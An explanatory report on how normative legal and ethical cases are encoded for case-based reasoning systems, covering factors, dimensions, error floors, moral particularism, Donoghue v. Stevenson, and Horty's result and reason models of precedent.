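# How much detail to keep when encoding normative cases: propositions, degrees, structure and text

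## What a case representation is and what it is for

A case representation, or *encoding*, is the form in which a computer system stores a past case for comparison with new ones. The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence whose programs tackle a new problem by looking up similar ones that people have already solved. This report is about *normative cases*, each of which consists of a described situation and a verdict on what was permitted, required or owed in it. For example, a court rules that a company misused a rival's trade secret, or an ethics board finds that an engineer should have warned a client.

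Anglo-American courts follow *stare decisis*, the standard that similar cases should get similar decisions, but Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, point out that the standard doesn't define "similar". Everyday resemblance is little help in deciding this. Bench-Capon (2017), in *HYPO'S legacy*, recalls a line of cases in which judges treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly like an automobile. Each was dangerous without looking it. A program could match these cases if it stored "dangerous, but not visibly so" for each object, but not if it stored only the objects' names.

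### From events to a verdict

In a lawsuit, that kind of abstraction comes fairly late. A court begins with evidence (testimony, documents, video) and draws factual conclusions from it, believing each to some degree. It then accepts the conclusions that meet the standard of proof as facts, treats them all as equally true from then on, and rejects the rest. Next, someone decides which legally relevant features the facts establish, for instance that the plaintiff took security measures. These features bear on the issues in dispute, and the issues determine the verdict. Bench-Capon warns against confusing how firmly the court believes a fact with how strongly the fact favors a side. For example, the evidence of a bribe may barely meet the standard of proof, but the bribe may still strongly favor one side.

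Programs start at different points on this path. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) compares five systems by the layers they cover, and only one starts from evidence. For the other four, people do the earlier steps before the program runs.

### Why every encoding discards something

An encoding is a function *f* from *S*, the set of possible situations, to *C*, the set of codes a system can store. The code *f*(*s*) is the *fact situation*, the encoded facts of a case without its verdict. A stored case is the pair (*f*(*s*), *v*), where *v* is the verdict. The *case base* is the set of decided cases the system reasons from.

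Situations differ in endlessly many ways and codes are finite, so some different situations must share a code. The system cannot treat those situations differently, because it computes everything about a case from *f*(*s*). This is usually desirable, because some differences, such as the color of the plaintiff's carpet in a trade-secret case, should not affect the verdict. It is a problem when there is a *collision*, where two cases receive the same encoding but deserve different verdicts.

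A list of *n* true-or-false propositions allows 2ⁿ codes. CATO, a well-known program for trade-secret law, uses 26 propositions, which allow about 67 million codes, far more than there are trade-secret cases. But none of these codes can record the degree to which something was present in a case.

Calling *f* a function also assumes that the same situation always gets the same code. Two people reading the same file may well disagree.

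### Three families, and where dimensions fit

In *Representation in case-based reasoning*, Bergmann, Kolodner and Plaza (2006) sort case representations into three families. A feature-vector case, also called propositional, is a row of attributes with values. A structured or relational case consists of objects and the relations between them, and one case can contain another. A textual case stays close to the document. Older textual systems picked out relevant words and phrases and linked cases that shared them, which suited material like bug reports. The choice of family largely determines how a program measures similarity. Distances between feature vectors are easy to compute, search-engine techniques work on textual cases, and structured cases often need matching algorithms that contain a good deal of domain knowledge.

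The legal version of propositional representation describes a case by its *factors*, which are true-or-false propositions that each count for one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) describes factors as stereotypical fact patterns, at a level between raw facts and legal conclusions. Factors are defeasible, meaning that a factor favors its side without guaranteeing a win. *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (Prakken, 2021) uses two disjoint sets of factors, Pro for one outcome and Con for the other. A fact situation is any subset of Pro ∪ Con. *Factor ascription* means deciding, from the facts or text, which factors a case has.

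A *dimension* is a feature whose values are ordered so that moving in one direction increasingly favors one side. A standard example is the number of people to whom a company disclosed its secret, since each further disclosure weakens the company's claim. A dimension is formally an attribute with a value, so it belongs with the feature vectors. It holds more information than a proposition but less than a structured case, which can also record who told whom. *Binning* replaces a dimension's values with a few consecutive ranges, which brings it closer to a proposition.

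GREBE, a program that Karl Branting published in 1991, is a legal example of the structured kind. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) describes GREBE's cases as semantic networks, which are graphs of concepts and relations. In a blind test, a legal expert graded GREBE's analyses alongside those of law students. Rissland and colleagues, including Branting, report that the program compared favorably.

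A system can use more than one family of representation. BankXX, a program for personal bankruptcy law, represented cases as collections of facts, points in a space of dimensions, bundles of citations and prototypical stories. It searched all four for material to use in arguments.

### One incident in four forms

Researchers have already tried reasoning from cases in care robots. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, built an approach of this sort into both a simulated robot and a real one. The incident below is invented. As text it reads:

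> Rosa, who is 84, lives alone with a care robot that her daughter Karin pays for. On Tuesday evening Rosa slips in the kitchen and bruises her hip. The robot helps her up. Rosa is lucid and annoyed with herself, and she asks the robot not to tell Karin, who has been talking about nursing homes. Fourteen hours later Karin calls and asks the robot how her mother is.

Suppose a review panel rules that the robot was permitted to keep the secret. That verdict completes the normative case and stays the same however the case is encoded.

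As a graph of who did what to whom, the incident becomes a set of labeled links:

- Karin → *is daughter of* → Rosa
- Karin → *pays for* → robot
- robot → *helped up* → Rosa
- Rosa → *asked* → robot: (robot → *hides fall from* → Karin)
- Karin → *proposed to* → Rosa: (Rosa → *moves to* → nursing home)
- Karin → *asked* → robot: (condition of Rosa)

Three of the links have something else nested inside them. Rosa's request, for example, is about an act by the robot toward a third person, and a flat row of attributes has no natural place for that act.

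As a row of graded values:

| Dimension | Value | A higher value favors |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of injury (0 to 10) | 2 | telling Karin |
| Hours since the fall | 14 | keeping the secret |
| Decision-making capacity (0 to 10) | 9 | keeping the secret |

The direction of the second row is a judgment. It assumes that the danger of a hidden injury fades as the hours pass.

As four propositions, all of them true here:

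- Rosa asked the robot to keep the fall secret (for keeping it).
- Rosa can make her own decisions (for keeping it).
- The fall injured Rosa (for telling).
- Karin asked about her mother's condition (for telling).

Four propositions allow 16 codes, while the graded row allows 8,833 if the scores are whole numbers and the hours run from 0 to 72. To derive the third proposition from the row, somebody has to choose a threshold. If any score above zero counts as an injury, Rosa's bruise gets the same code as a broken hip. If only a score of 4 or more counts, the code doesn't record the bruise.

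The four forms can't be strictly ranked by detail, because the row and the graph each contain something the other lacks. The row has a number for the injury, while the graph has Karin's remarks about nursing homes, which no score could replace. The paragraph contains more than either, but it is also an encoding, and it omits whether Rosa hit her head, which a panel would surely want to know.

### What people want encodings for

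How much of this detail to keep depends on what the system has to do. If it predicts verdicts, a detail is worth keeping when it improves the forecast, and short lists of factors do well. Bench-Capon credits factor-based programs with predicting the outcome in more than 90% of cases. People have usually assigned the factors by hand in such tests, so the program skips a hard part of the work. Predictions may even improve with details that no verdict should rest on, such as the name of the judge.

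Binding later decisions requires more of a representation. A *forced outcome* is a verdict on a new case that the decided cases require under a stated model. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two well-known models of this kind. Under the *result model*, if a side won a decided case, it must also win any new case that is at least as strong for it. In the *reason model*, each decided case also records which of the winning side's factors sufficed for the verdict. Ilaria Canavotto, John Horty and Eric Pacuit have been exploring the reason model for one possible application, a robot childminder, according to the seminar report *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023).

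The level of detail affects the coverage and consistency of a case base that is meant to bind later decisions. *Coverage* is the share of possible new cases for which the case base forces an outcome. *Consistency* is the share of decided cases whose verdict no other decided case contradicts under the model in use. Under the result model, if a new case is at least as strong as some precedent, it remains so after a factor is removed from the list, so coverage can rise but never fall. Contradictions between decided cases also remain, so consistency can fall but never rise. A shorter list settles more cases, including some that the original judges would have wanted to decide the other way.

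When cases are used for explanation, the right amount of detail depends on who is asking. Researchers have treated a classifier's training data as a body of precedents and justified the classifier's output by citing those precedents. Participants at the seminar that Ciabattoni and colleagues report on discussed an imaginary system that predicts whether a patient will be alive in five years. They concluded that its designer and its user need explanations at different levels of abstraction.

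Sparse encodings make proofs easier. Because his cases are plain sets, Prakken can prove that when no decided cases conflict, an outcome is forced exactly when some precedent with that outcome has no relevant difference from the new case. A program can check for relevant differences by comparing two lists. It cannot do the same with two paragraphs of prose until someone defines when one paragraph is at least as strong as another.

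### From HYPO to CATO and partway back

The field started with dimensions. Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley developed HYPO in the 1980s for US trade-secret law, and Rissland and colleagues call it the first legal program to reason with actual precedents. It had 33 cases and 13 dimensions, and a typical case used no more than four or five of the dimensions. The dimensions differed in how many values they could take. The number of disclosures could take any value, security measures had eight levels, from minimal measures to nondisclosure agreements with employees, and several dimensions had just two values. Bribery was in effect a factor, with only one value, because paying a bribe hurts the defendant but not paying one doesn't help.

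In the 1990s Ashley and Vincent Aleven built CATO, which replaced dimensions with 26 factors and had 148 cases. The eight levels of security became two factors, one for no security measures and one for everything above the bottom level. CATO was built to teach law students to argue that a precedent differs from the case at hand, and for that it is enough to see which factors the two cases share. In a controlled experiment it taught the basic skills as well as an accomplished human instructor did. CATO also arranged its factors in a *factor hierarchy*, a graph in which factors support or oppose intermediate concepts, which in turn bear on the verdict.

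Outside the classroom, the simplification had a drawback. With factors, the analyst decides where a dimension stops favoring one side before any argument begins, so neither party can dispute the point inside the system. Researchers still adopted factors widely and continue to use them. Zhang and Ashley recently used CATO's 26 factors to study the internal activations of three open language models. A simple classifier trained on those activations identified almost perfectly whether a short generated passage expressed a given factor. A classifier given only words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the first classifier may have detected the wording that usually expresses a factor rather than the factor itself.

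Formal work has since been putting detail back. Horty defined his models of precedent for factors in 2011 and later adapted them to dimensions. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2017), in *Dimensions and values for legal CBR*, objected that two recent attempts to formalize dimensions in effect turned them back into factors, although balancing dimensions requires the magnitudes themselves. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, defend a version of the reason model that includes the concepts between base-level factors and issues, against Bench-Capon's view that these concepts play no part in how precedents constrain. In 2017 Bench-Capon saw no consensus forming on dimensions like the one on factors.

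Part of the difficulty is that someone has to supply whatever detail a model requires. Prakken observes that people often cannot say whether a particular value, such as three disclosures, counts for or against the plaintiff. His own model requires them to say only which direction of change helps which side.

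## What a list of propositions leaves out, and when the loss matters

Every encoding discards something, but the loss matters only if the verdict depends on what was discarded. An encoding *f* is good enough if it has no collisions, meaning that whenever *f*(*s*) = *f*(*t*), the situations *s* and *t* deserve the same verdict. The same encoding can be good enough for one kind of verdict and not for another. A list of propositions may be detailed enough to settle whether a company owes damages but much too coarse to settle how much it owes.

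### The error floor

Suppose 40 decided cases share one code, and the plaintiff won 28 of them and lost 12. A rule that uses only the code must treat all 40 alike. Always picking the plaintiff matches 28 verdicts, and picking at random can't improve on that. A rule that picks the plaintiff with probability *p* matches 28*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 + 16*p* verdicts on average, which is never more than 28. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 12 in 40, or 30%. This limit applies to any predictor given only the code, whether it is a lookup table, a large language model or a panel of judges.

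The same count works for a whole case base. If the cases with code *c* went one way *a* times and the other way *b* times, the expected number of errors on that code is at least the smaller of *a* and *b*, whatever the rule. The sum of these minimums over all codes is the encoding's *error floor*.

Extra detail can lower the floor but never raise it. Suppose the designer adds a proposition about whether the plaintiff told more than ten outsiders, and it splits the 40 cases into a group that went 26 to 2 for the plaintiff and a group that went 10 to 2 for the defendant. The floor drops from 12 errors to 4. A lower floor doesn't prove that the new detail matters, because adding the docket number would give every case its own code and drop the floor to zero.

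The verdict a case received can also differ from the one it deserved. If the courts got the 12 defendant wins wrong, or decided them under an older standard, the encoding isn't at fault. Somebody has to read the cases to find out. Even a unanimous record of 40 to 0 doesn't prove that the encoding is good, because an exception may not have come to court yet.

If the case base is meant to bind later decisions, the loss affects more than 12 cases. Under the result model, every plaintiff win contradicts every defendant win with the same code, so all 40 cases count as inconsistent, and the forty-first would have to be decided for both sides. The same problem arises under the reason model, because each plaintiff win ranks the plaintiff's reason above everything on the defendant's side, and each defendant win does the reverse.

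### What gets lost

The most obvious loss is degree. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, quote the court in Emery v. Marcan, a trade-secret case, as saying that showing drawings of parts to a limited number of outsiders need not destroy secrecy. If a list's only proposition about disclosure is "the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders", a company that showed its drawings to three suppliers is encoded the same way as one that showed them to three hundred. CATO partly addressed this with a separate, much stronger factor for disclosure in a public forum.

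Lists also leave out who stands in which relation to whom. Suppose one of two patients on a ward consents to an operation, and a surgeon then operates on one of them. "A patient consented" and "a surgeon operated on a patient" are both true whether or not the surgeon chose the right patient. A designer can add the proposition "the patient on whom the surgeon operated had consented", but only after thinking of the question. The number of such propositions also grows quickly. A single relation, such as "may make decisions for", requires 20 of them for five people, one for each ordered pair.

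A plain list doesn't distinguish what is false from what nobody knows. The proposition "Rosa hit her head" is missing from the list both when the care robot didn't see her fall and when it saw her land on her hip. Absence can be ambiguous even when all the facts are known. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give three reasons why CATO's factor for disclosures to outsiders might be missing from a case: the plaintiff made no disclosures, made too few to matter, or disclosed the information publicly, so a stronger factor applies instead. They see no need to mark unknown factors in decided cases, because a factor that the court's opinion doesn't mention played no role in the decision. That is reasonable for precedents, but it doesn't help with a new case whose facts are still coming in. Some formal models do mark the difference between false and unknown.

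A list of propositions can contain every relevant fact and still mislead if a feature favors an outcome or counts against it depending on other features. Suppose a family welcomes a joke at a party but not a dull remark, and welcomes an earnest remark at a funeral but not a joke. The propositions "the remark is funny" and "the occasion is a funeral" give these four remarks four different codes. But if the designer turns funniness into a factor, it has to favor one side. If it favors welcoming the remark, the case for welcoming the joke at the funeral is at least as strong as the case for the earnest remark, so the result model requires the family to welcome the joke. If it counts against welcoming the remark, the case for the dull remark at the party is at least as strong as the case for the joke, so the family should have welcomed the dull remark. Either way, the model contradicts two of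 the four verdicts. Researchers use an artificial set of welfare-benefit cases for testing that contains a feature of this sort.

It is also hard to tell from a list how much reasons weigh together. When two doctors advise against sending a patient home, their warnings together carry more weight than either alone if both examined the patient, but little more than one warning if the second doctor copied the first one's note. A list with an entry for each doctor looks the same in both cases. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, treat the way reasons accumulate as a separate topic from the weight of single reasons. Models that compare sets of factors don't have to add up weights, but they leave some combinations undecided. If factor A lost to factor D in one case and factor B lost to D in another, the two decisions don't settle whether A and B together would also lose.

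Finally, a list may describe the moment of the decision and omit how the situation came about. Suppose two men each strike an attacker who has a knife, and neither can retreat. One was walking home, and the other had started the fight to have an excuse to strike. A list that described only the moment of the blow would be the same for both. CATO avoids some such collisions because several of its factors cover earlier events, such as whether the defendant got the information by bribery or deception.

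### Holism about reasons

Two of these losses, direction and combined weight, have a counterpart in moral philosophy. Moral particularism, whose best-known defender is Jonathan Dancy, holds that sound moral judgment doesn't depend on principles. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, Dancy compares principles to crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need.

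The argument for particularism usually starts from how reasons behave. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes a three-level framework that particularists share with many of their opponents. The bottom level consists of ordinary facts about an act. Some of these facts are reasons for or against the act, each with a weight, and the reasons together determine whether the act is right. A factor-based system has the same three levels, with factors in the middle and the verdict at the top.

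Dancy's claim about the step from facts to reasons, called *holism*, is that a fact that is a reason for an act in one situation may be a reason against it, or no reason at all, in another. For example, the agent's enjoyment of an act is usually a reason for it, but when Tyler tortures a cat for fun, the enjoyment allegedly makes things worse. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but allegedly not if you had stolen it. Dancy's claim about the step from reasons to rightness is that reasons don't always combine by simple addition.

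Holism is a claim about what is possible, so even if it is true of every feature, it doesn't rule out factors with a fixed side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that holism is compatible with some features being reasons of the same force and direction in every actual case. Someone who builds a trade-secret system can therefore accept holism and still find that bribery favors the plaintiff in every case the system will meet. The family's four remarks, on the other hand, cause trouble even if holism is false of most features. A designer needs to know how a particular feature behaves in a particular field.

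Philosophers also disagree about how far holism extends. Dancy has conceded that a few reasons may never change direction, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain. Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses a weaker particularism on which only some features vary. That version is the most useful to a designer, who could then check the features one at a time.

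### Replies to holism

One reply keeps the general rules but allows exceptions. In *Reasons as Defaults*, John Horty treats a reason as a default, a rule that applies unless something defeats it. A stronger default that points the other way can override it, or something can *undercut* it, so that it no longer supplies a reason at all. "If you borrowed a book from someone, return it to them" is a default, and the fact that the lender stole the book undercuts it. In the cat example, one rule undercuts the usual default about enjoyment, and another makes enjoyment of cruelty count against the act. Enjoyment changes from a reason for the act to a reason against it, as holism says it can, but a finite set of rules determines when this happens. So holism alone doesn't show that morality lacks principles.

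The difference between a defeated reason and an undercut one affects how to encode real cases. In K & G Oil Tool v. G & G Fishing Tool, the defendant had reverse-engineered the plaintiff's product, which normally helps a defendant, but had used restricted materials to do it. CATO encodes each of these facts as a factor, and the plaintiff's factor outweighs the defendant's. On a default reading, the restricted materials might instead cancel the defense. Both readings give the same verdict in this case, but they can give different verdicts in a later case with an additional factor for the defendant, because the reverse-engineering factor can combine with the new one only if it is outweighed rather than canceled.

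Defaults allow the same feature to switch sides, so they don't support giving each factor a fixed side. They also make cases harder to compare, because an extra fact may remove or reverse a reason, and a program has to work through the rules for each case before it can compare their factors. Somebody also has to write down the exceptions. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, adds that default reasons based on what is normal have no definite degree of generality, because how often they hold depends on how the world happens to be. A sound default could therefore fail in most of the cases that reach a court.

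Describing the feature more finely does preserve fixed sides. "I borrowed the book from you" can change sides, but "I borrowed the book from you and you are its rightful owner" is much more stable. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Roger Crisp makes the related objection that Dancy's examples are of non-ultimate reasons. On this view, borrowing matters only because of a deeper reason, such as what people owe to rightful owners, and that reason need not vary. In the family's case, the contradiction disappears if the factors are "funny at a party" and "earnest at a funeral", since both favor welcoming the remark.

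This has drawbacks too. If a feature's direction depends on *k* yes-or-no circumstances, the designer may need as many as 2ᵏ versions of it. Each version fits fewer cases, so precedents that rely on it bind less often. Finer descriptions also tend to require more judgment from whoever ascribes the factors, who must first settle questions such as who owns the book. At the extreme, a single proposition such as "the remark suited the occasion" always favors the same side and never produces a collision, but whoever ascribes it must already have decided the case.

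Descriptions can also be too detailed. Berker mentions that an easy way to get a feature that never changes direction is to include the complete situation in it, as in "telling a lie in exactly these circumstances". Such a feature can't change direction because it occurs in only one set of circumstances, and for the same reason it can't link one case to another.

Berker's own criticism targets the combination of Dancy's two claims, in the strong form where no finite formula describes how reasons combine. Particularists say that the step from facts to reasons varies without limit, and so does the step from reasons to rightness. Berker argues that this leaves unclear what they mean by a "reason for" an act. One natural definition is that a reason is what would settle the matter if it were the only relevant feature. But that fixes the reason's direction in every case, which contradicts holism.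 Another is that a reason for an act contributes to making it right, but this makes sense only under some ways of combining reasons. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the weights of two reasons, positive if they favor the act and negative if they oppose it. If the total is *r*₁ + *r*₂, strengthening a reason for the act always raises the total. If the total is *r*₁ × *r*₂, with *r*₁ = 3 and *r*₂ = −2, it equals −6. Raising *r*₁ to 4 then lowers the total to −8, so it is odd to say that *r*₁ counts in favor of the act.

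Berker calls a way of combining reasons quasi-additive if reasons for an act always help it and reasons against it always hurt it. The result model makes much the same assumption about factors, namely that adding a factor for a side never weakens that side. Berker's argument therefore supports the assumption once we know which side a factor favors. It doesn't show that having borrowed a book always favors returning it, so it can't justify assigning a fixed side to a raw fact.

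Piller (2006), in *Particularism and the structure of reasons*, accepts holism but finds it uninteresting. Principles can still hold for being "normatively connected", Piller's term for a weaker relation than being a reason. This suggests storing a case's relevant features without assigning them sides, and using later rules to determine which way each one counts.

### A snail, a noxious object or a defect

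Even if a feature always favors the same side, its description can be narrow or broad. The legal theorist Julius Stone illustrated the problem with *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, which shaped the modern law of negligence in Britain. According to Lord Buckmaster's speech in *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v. Stevenson*, in August 1928 Mrs. Donoghue drank a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought her. The bottle contained the decomposed remains of a snail, which nobody could detect until she had drunk most of it. She said she suffered from shock and severe gastroenteritis, and she sued the manufacturer, with whom she had no contract. The House of Lords allowed her claim to proceed by three votes to two, with Buckmaster dissenting.

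A snail is also a noxious object, and its presence in a bottle is a defect. The bottle has several descriptions as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists four: a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and something that can cause injury if its maker is negligent. Three descriptions of the snail and four of the bottle already make 12 possible precedents. Some of them give different answers in later cases:

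| What the precedent covers | Glass in a lemonade bottle | Chemical residue in underwear | Loose wheel on a new car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A snail in a beverage | no | no | no |
| A noxious object in a consumable | yes | no | no |
| A noxious substance or object in an article for human use | yes | yes | no |
| Any defect in a thing that can cause injury | yes | yes | yes |

All four descriptions are true of the ginger beer, so we can't tell from the facts alone which one to store. The speeches also describe the case at more than one level of generality. Lord Macmillan, in the majority, summarized Mrs. Donoghue's complaint first as a failure to keep snails out of the bottles and then as a failure to inspect the bottles for foreign matter.

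Lawyers look to the court's reasoning to choose a level. The reasoning usually supports one level more than another, but according to the encyclopedia's entry, it sometimes leaves the matter open. Later courts may help. According to Justice Edelman of the Supreme Court of Western Australia, the Privy Council stated the rule of the case a little more than three years after the decision, in a dispute over underwear that contained a chemical residue.

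According to Arthur Goodhart's "material facts" theory, which Professor Lücke discusses in *Ratio Decidendi*, the rule of a case consists of the facts that the judge treated as material, together with the decision. Stone objected that the theory doesn't yield a single rule, because each material fact can be stated at several levels of generality. The objection applies directly to factor ascription, since an encoder told to record the material facts could still record the same fact as a snail or, more generally, as a defect.

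An encoder could store all the levels at once, much as Bench-Capon and Atkinson recommend for degrees, where a case with a strong factor should also get the weaker factors on the same dimension. That still leaves open which levels a new case has to match. Suppose the code for Donoghue contains "snail", "noxious object" and "defect", all for the plaintiff. Under the result model, a new case must match all three, so the precedent doesn't bind even in the case of the glass. Under the reason model, somebody has to answer Stone's question by recording which of the three sufficed.

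The chosen level of detail may also need to change later. Common-law courts can *distinguish* a precedent, that is, decline to follow it because of a factual difference that its rule didn't mention. In the encyclopedia's example, a trustee transfers trust property in breach of trust to someone who receives it as a gift, and a court rules that the recipient must return it. Later, a court lets another recipient keep such property because she had relied on the gift to her disadvantage. The later ruling must still support the result in the earlier case, so someone has to check whether the first recipient had also relied on the gift. If the encoding recorded only the facts that seemed material at the time, it may not include this one. This is a good reason to keep the full judgment on file even when the system reasons from a short list of propositions.

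### The case for leaving things out

Storing every detail of a case would prevent collisions. Most moral philosophers accept *supervenience*, the principle that two situations can't differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. Under this principle, situations that deserve different verdicts would always get different codes. But any two situations differ at least in time or place, so no precedent would exactly match a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism reports wide agreement that generalizations from complete descriptions don't count as moral principles, partly because they include so much irrelevant information.

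Irrelevant differences cause problems even when each case is encoded with only a handful of factors. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe two precedents, both won by the plaintiff. In one, the plaintiff's security measures outweighed the fact that others could have reverse-engineered the product. In the other, restrictions on the plaintiff's disclosures of the secret outweighed the disclosures themselves. A new case with all four factors should clearly go to the plaintiff, but under the reason model neither precedent settles it, because each lacks one of the defendant's two factors.

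The paper proposes comparing cases one legal issue at a time, so that a difference on one issue doesn't block a precedent on another. It cites IBP, a prediction program adapted from CATO that worked this way. IBP gave a prediction, right or wrong, in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a system that compared whole cases. IBP didn't have to delete any factors to achieve this, because it set each factor aside only on the issues where that factor was irrelevant.

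Extra detail may also lead a system to base its decisions on the wrong things. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that any sensible description of a moral choice must separate the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. In their example, an agent can buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. It matters that people are dying for lack of a doctor, but not that the doctors have brown eyes. An agent that donates because of the doctors' eye color does the right thing for a bad reason. If the charity's doctors happened to have brown eyes in every past case, a program that learned from those cases could easily pick up the same rule, and the error would stay hidden until a case involved doctors with a different eye color.

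A program can't directly use a fact that the encoding leaves out, such as eye color, but it may use a substitute. In a segregated city, a list that omits a person's ethnicity but includes their ZIP code can reveal nearly as much as a list that includes both.

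## Encoding a case as factors for and against

A list of factors loses information, but it lets us state exactly when past decisions settle a new case. John Horty published the standard definitions in 2011, and *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) related the reason model to earlier programs and theories.

*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) lists CATO's factors, 13 for the plaintiff and 13 for the defendant. A decided case is a triple (*W*, *L*, *s*), where *s* is the side that won, *W* is the set of factors in the case for that side, and *L* is the set for the side that lost. A new case has no winner yet. To ask whether *s* must win it, let *S* be the set of its factors for *s* and *T* the set for the other side.

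### The result model

Under the result model, the case base forces a win for *s* if it contains a precedent (*W*, *L*, *s*) such that

*W* ⊆ *S* and *T* ⊆ *L*.

The new case has every factor that favored the earlier winner, and it has no factor favoring the other side that was absent from the earlier case.

The definition doesn't use weights. Van Woerkom (2025) explains in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* that nobody has measured how much support a factor gives, so it is hard to weigh one set of factors against another. But once a court has found that one set outweighs an opposing set, that set should still outweigh the other if factors are added to it or removed from the opposing set. The definition doesn't count factors either. Horty and Bench-Capon point out that one factor may easily outweigh several, and that the number of factors depends partly on how the analyst divided up the facts.

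The definition assumes that an extra factor never weakens the side it favors, the same assumption that caused trouble with the family's jokes. In the standard counterexample, a man dislikes jogging in heat or rain alone but enjoys it when it is both hot and raining. Horty and Bench-Capon deal with a similar example by adding a third factor, "hot and wet", which favors jogging. A precedent against jogging on a hot, dry day then doesn't bind on a hot, wet one, because the new case has a factor for jogging that the precedent lacked.

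### Two precedents and a new case

Prakken illustrates the models with six of CATO's factors:

| Factor | Favors | Precedent 1 | Precedent 2 | New case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant deceived the plaintiff | plaintiff | yes | | |
| The defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee | plaintiff | | yes | yes |
| The plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | | yes |
| The information is obtainable elsewhere | defendant | yes | yes | |
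| The product is reverse-engineerable | defendant | | | yes |
| The plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | defendant | yes | yes | yes |
| **Winner** | | plaintiff | defendant | ? |

Only precedent 1 could force a win for the plaintiff. Its winning factors were deception and security measures. The new case has security measures but no deception, so *W* ⊆ *S* fails. The new defendant can also argue that the product is reverse-engineerable, which the defendant in precedent 1 could not, so *T* ⊆ *L* fails too. Either failure alone would stop the precedent from binding.

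Only precedent 2 could force a win for the defendant. The defendant won it because the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it, but in the new case the information is not listed as obtainable elsewhere. The new plaintiff also took security measures, while bribery was the only factor favoring the plaintiff in precedent 2. So the court may decide either way. A theory of precedent should allow this freedom, since common law, as Horty (2025) describes it, constrains later courts but lets them respond creatively to new situations.

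Six factors allow 64 fact situations, and the two precedents settle 12 of them, or about 19%. Precedent 1 settles those with deception and security measures but without reverse-engineerability. The other three factors can each be present or absent, which makes 2³ = 8 situations. Precedent 2 requires two of the defendant's factors and neither deception nor security measures. That leaves two factors free, which makes four more situations.

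### Recording a smaller reason

The result model treats everything in the winner's favor as necessary. In precedent 1, however, the court may have thought that the deception was enough and that the security measures merely helped. The reason model can record this by adding to each case a *reason R*, a subset of *W* that the court considered sufficient to outweigh all of *L*. If *R* = *W* in every case, the reason model is equivalent to the result model, which is why *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special kind of reason model.

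Each decision ranks *R*, and any set for the same side that contains *R*, above *L* and any subset of *L*. A case base is inconsistent if it ranks each of two sets above the other. A consistent case base forces an outcome if every way of deciding the opposite would make it inconsistent.

A case whose only factors are deception and disclosure is open under the result model, because it lacks the security measures present in precedent 1. Under the reason model, the plaintiff must win this case if we record deception alone as the reason in precedent 1. A judge could find for the defendant only by citing disclosure, which would rank disclosure above deception. But precedent 1 ranks deception above disclosure and outside availability combined, and therefore above disclosure alone. With deception recorded as the reason, precedent 1 settles 16 fact situations instead of 8, and total coverage rises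 to 20 out of 64, or about 31%.

Prakken's new case remains open because it has no deception and its product is reverse-engineerable. It would remain open even if we recorded disclosure alone as the reason in precedent 2, as *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* does with the same two precedents. That change would raise coverage to 24 out of 64, but the court in precedent 2 didn't weigh security measures against the disclosure. In general, a smaller reason makes it easier for a new case to match the winner's factors, but it doesn't help when the other side has a new factor.

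A stricter rule would ignore new factors for the other side. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* mentions a strict model in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies to the new case. Under that rule the two precedents conflict. The information in precedent 1 was also obtainable elsewhere and disclosed, so the reason for the defendant's win in precedent 2 applies to precedent 1, yet the plaintiff won that case.

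The reason model also limits the reasons that a court may give in an open case. If a case has the facts of precedent 2 plus security measures, neither precedent binds, so the court may find for the plaintiff. But its reason must include the security measures, because under precedent 2 the same two defendant's factors rank above bribery alone.

The difficulty is identifying *R*. Horty and Bench-Capon assume for simplicity that every case has a single, plain rule, but they acknowledge that judges rarely state one explicitly. The choice of reason matters because a shorter reason binds more future cases. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that different readers may extract different reasons from the same decision. They also discuss Adam Rigoni's objection about courts that give several independent grounds. In a case about a yacht basin, the trial judge awarded attorney's fees on three grounds and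 considered each sufficient. Bench-Capon and Atkinson would record all the reasons, so that a later case needs to match only one. An encoder who can't identify the reason can still use the result model, which binds fewer cases but doesn't require interpreting the opinion.

### Checking for relevant differences

Definitions that refer to every possible way of deciding a case sound laborious to apply, but Prakken's test for relevant differences gives the same answer with much less work. A *relevant difference* between a precedent that *s* won and a new case is either a factor in the precedent's reason that the new case lacks, or a factor for the other side that the new case has and the precedent lacks. As a set, the relevant differences are

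(*R* \ *S*) ∪ (*T* \ *L*),

where *A* \ *B* means the members of *A* that are not in *B*. If the case base is consistent, it forces a win for *s* exactly when this set is empty for some precedent that *s* won.

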